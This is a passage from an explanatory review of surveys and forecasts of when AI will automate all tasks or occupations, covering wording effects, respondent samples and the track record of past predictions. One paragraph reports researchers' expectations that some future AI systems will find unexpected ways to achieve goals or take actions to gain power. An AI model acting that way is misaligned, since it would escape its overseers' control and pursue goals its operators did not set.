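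Governments could slow automation to protect wages. Korinek and Suh simulated this for their baseline AGI scenario, with a government that starts to slow automation after 14 years. Wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. A country might accept that loss if it had no rivals, but otherwise it would also become poorer and weaker relative to them each year. Amodei has similarly argued that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

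Competitive pressure to replace people with machines is weaker where a single body sets the rules for everyone. A chess federation can ban engines because every player in its tournaments has to obey, and a state can require human judges because litigants cannot take their case to a cheaper court. Customers who want a human singer will also keep paying for one. A worker's wish to stay protects the job much less, because a competitor can ignore it.

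## Surveys and forecasts

Economic models can assume that machines will one day do everything, but they don't show whether or when that will happen. Estimates from researchers and forecasters differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from how surveys word the question.

### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues answered a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group of 1,714 estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

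Another 774 respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". The group's forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. Both wordings included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

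The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. They should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 version of the survey, in which full automation also came much later than high-level machine intelligence, reaching a 50% chance only after 122 years.

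Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several:

- Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have changed their expectations.
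- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The second explanation seems the most promising. The date for "every" job depends on the hardest job, and this group had just been thinking about hard jobs, so its later date may reflect more careful thought about what "every" requires.

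### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two forms. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each development. The other half gave the probability of each development within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For high-level machine intelligence, answers to the first form implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second.

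The effect on the occupation question was even larger. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined the raw answers. When respondents were asked for the year by which full automation had a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years away, but when they were asked for the chance within 50 years, the median was only 10%.

Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The combined forecast fairly summarizes the researchers' answers, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't make the result more accurate.

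Other writers usually mention only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. One of the six, *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), says that researchers expect "superhuman general-purpose AI" by 2047 with 50% likelihood. It doesn't mention that a differently worded question, about occupations, moved the date into the next century.

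### Newer forecasts

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method still lists the results as "coming soon". The closest recent equivalent is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and successful forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026.

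To count as AGI in the panel's forecast, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

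The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that AGI does arrive this century gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between the two dates. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a stricter definition, under which AI must beat "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

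Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses a list of tests instead. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and get high scores on sets of exam questions and programming problems. According to Bales and colleagues, the site's expected date was 2032 in January 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that by February 2026 the site's forecasters gave a 50% chance by 2033, so the date had barely moved.

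Some forecasts are much earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest's 2025 survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, includes two more. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, predicts that an "automated coder" will replace the programmers at an AI company in 2028. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027", but Lee objects that nobody will be able to score this prediction because the report doesn't define AGI.

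| Forecast | Must it work without human help? | Physical work included? | Human standard | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: every task | Yes ("unaided") | Not excluded | "Human workers" | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues: every occupation | Yes ("unaided") | Yes | "Human workers" | 2116 |
| AI Digest survey | Yes ("unaided") | Unclear | "Human workers" | 2030 |
| Expert panel: AGI | Not stated | No | Professional at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
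| Metaculus: AGI | For some tests | Yes, a model car | Mostly fixed test scores | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | Yes | No | An AI company's programmers | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| *State of AI Report* | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | 2027 |

None of these definitions specifies the median human, but a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

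The easier definition has the later forecast date. The expert panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, and it can fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. It should therefore arrive well before machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the panel's date is three years later than the 2047 forecast for those machines. The need for most panelists to agree may add some delay, and the two forecasts come from different groups of people.

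The AI Digest's survey question can be read in two ways. Epoch AI thinks the wording seems to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey as being about "every cognitive task".

In November 2026, some experts said superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). "As soon as" refers to the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one. Researchers in the 2023 survey had already given a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

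### Does anyone ask about agency?

No good survey covers whether human-level AI must be an agent, and most of the questions in the table assume an answer. A researcher might expect an oracle that surpasses every scientist but never acts on its own. Such a machine couldn't drive a truck or perform surgery unaided, so the researcher would have to answer "never" to both of Grace and colleagues' questions, the same answer as someone who expected AI to stop improving tomorrow. Both questions also require machines to do better than people, so the answers don't show when researchers expect machines to merely match people.

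Grace and colleagues came closest to asking about agency when they asked what traits AI systems would have in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one of the 11 traits, taking actions to gain power. These answers suggest that researchers expect some capable systems to be agents, but not that they think all capable systems must be.

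The expert panel's scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) combine agency with ability. In the slow scenario, AI is "merely a capable assistant to human workers", while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. Neither description is a good fit for a brilliant assistant that never acts alone.

The institute also misreported its first results on these scenarios. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, the experts were asked to estimate what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it, and that most would choose another, would answer 23%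 while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance of being the most common choice. The institute later corrected the wording.

There is no good survey on whether AGI is possible at all, either. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers could still expect another method to work. Similarly, the panel's remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI is impossible, that it comes after 2100, and that the panelists dispute whether it exists.

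Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans in the years after high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most respondents therefore thought a sudden leap was unlikely but possible.

### Who answers

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at the six venues, offered $50, and kept the invitation vague so that it would not especially attract people with strong views on AI risk. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, according to AI Impacts, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

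Other groups are less representative. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents to a well-known survey from 2012 and 2013 were among the most cited AI researchers, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI probably think it more achievable than other AI researchers do. The AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most had little experience in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its experts for their prominence, but they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which may have made their answers more considered.

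Forecasts clearly depend on who answers. The AI Digest's forecasters and the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues answered nearly the same question and gave dates 17 years apart, although AI had also advanced between the two surveys. But the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations arose within a single survey that assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents can't explain a gap that large.

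### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, especially in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached that level in July 2025. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

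The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025, the median member of the expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. The panel also underestimated progress in programming. Its median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of very hard problems by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score on one version of the test soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

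Researchers also seem to have misjudged which tasks would be hardest. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house about ten years before AI solved a famous mathematical problem. When they named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics. Perhaps they understood the difficulties of their own work better than those of an electrician.

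People who expected rapid progress have been better at predicting AI test scores. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted that AI would score 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by almost half. However, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. A forecaster can predict next year's scores well and still misjudge how much they matter.

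Four of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) were wrong, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than most. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

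This record is a reason to expect some milestones earlier than the surveys suggest, particularly where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about when machines will outperform people at everything, since that depends on when they master the last task. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy also had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risks. Some of the remaining questions may not settle the matter even when their deadlines pass. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so its result will depend on his judgment as well as on what machines can do.
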